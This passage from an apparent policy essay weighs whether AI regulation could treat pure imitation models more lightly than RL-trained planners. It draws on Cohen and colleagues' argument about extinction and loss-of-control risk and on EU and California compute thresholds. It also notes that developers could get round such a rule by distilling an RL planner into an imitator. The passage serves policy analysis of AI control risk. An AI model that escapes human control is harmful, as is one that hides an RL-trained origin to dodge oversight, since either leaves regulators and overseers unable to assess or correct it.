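A rule could give lighter treatment to models trained only to imitate. But according to Cohen and colleagues, all the leading language models are RL agents penalized for departing from a purely predictive model. The lighter treatment would therefore apply to the base models that products are built on, but to hardly any of the products. It would also have to end if someone else later trained such a base model with RL.

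Developers could get round such a rule by training a long-term planner with RL and then training a second network to copy it. The second network would be trained purely by imitation, but Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on the demonstrator being human. The rule would therefore have to depend on whose behaviour the network copied, which is hard to establish because the web already contains so much text by AI assistants.

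Existing laws classify AI systems by criteria such as the amount of computing used in training, rather than by whether the systems imitate or plan. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. This definition covers both imitators and planners. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and includes those used for later fine-tuning and RL, so operations used for imitation and for RL count equally.

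Regulators could add the distinction to these thresholds by requiring developers to report how much RL they used, how long the rewarded tasks were, and which AI systems produced their training data. A developer who wanted lighter treatment would have to show that the demonstrators were human and that nobody had later trained the model to achieve results. Even then, the developer should be exempt only from rules meant to prevent extinction or loss of control, because a model that accurately imitates a fraudster will also commit fraud.
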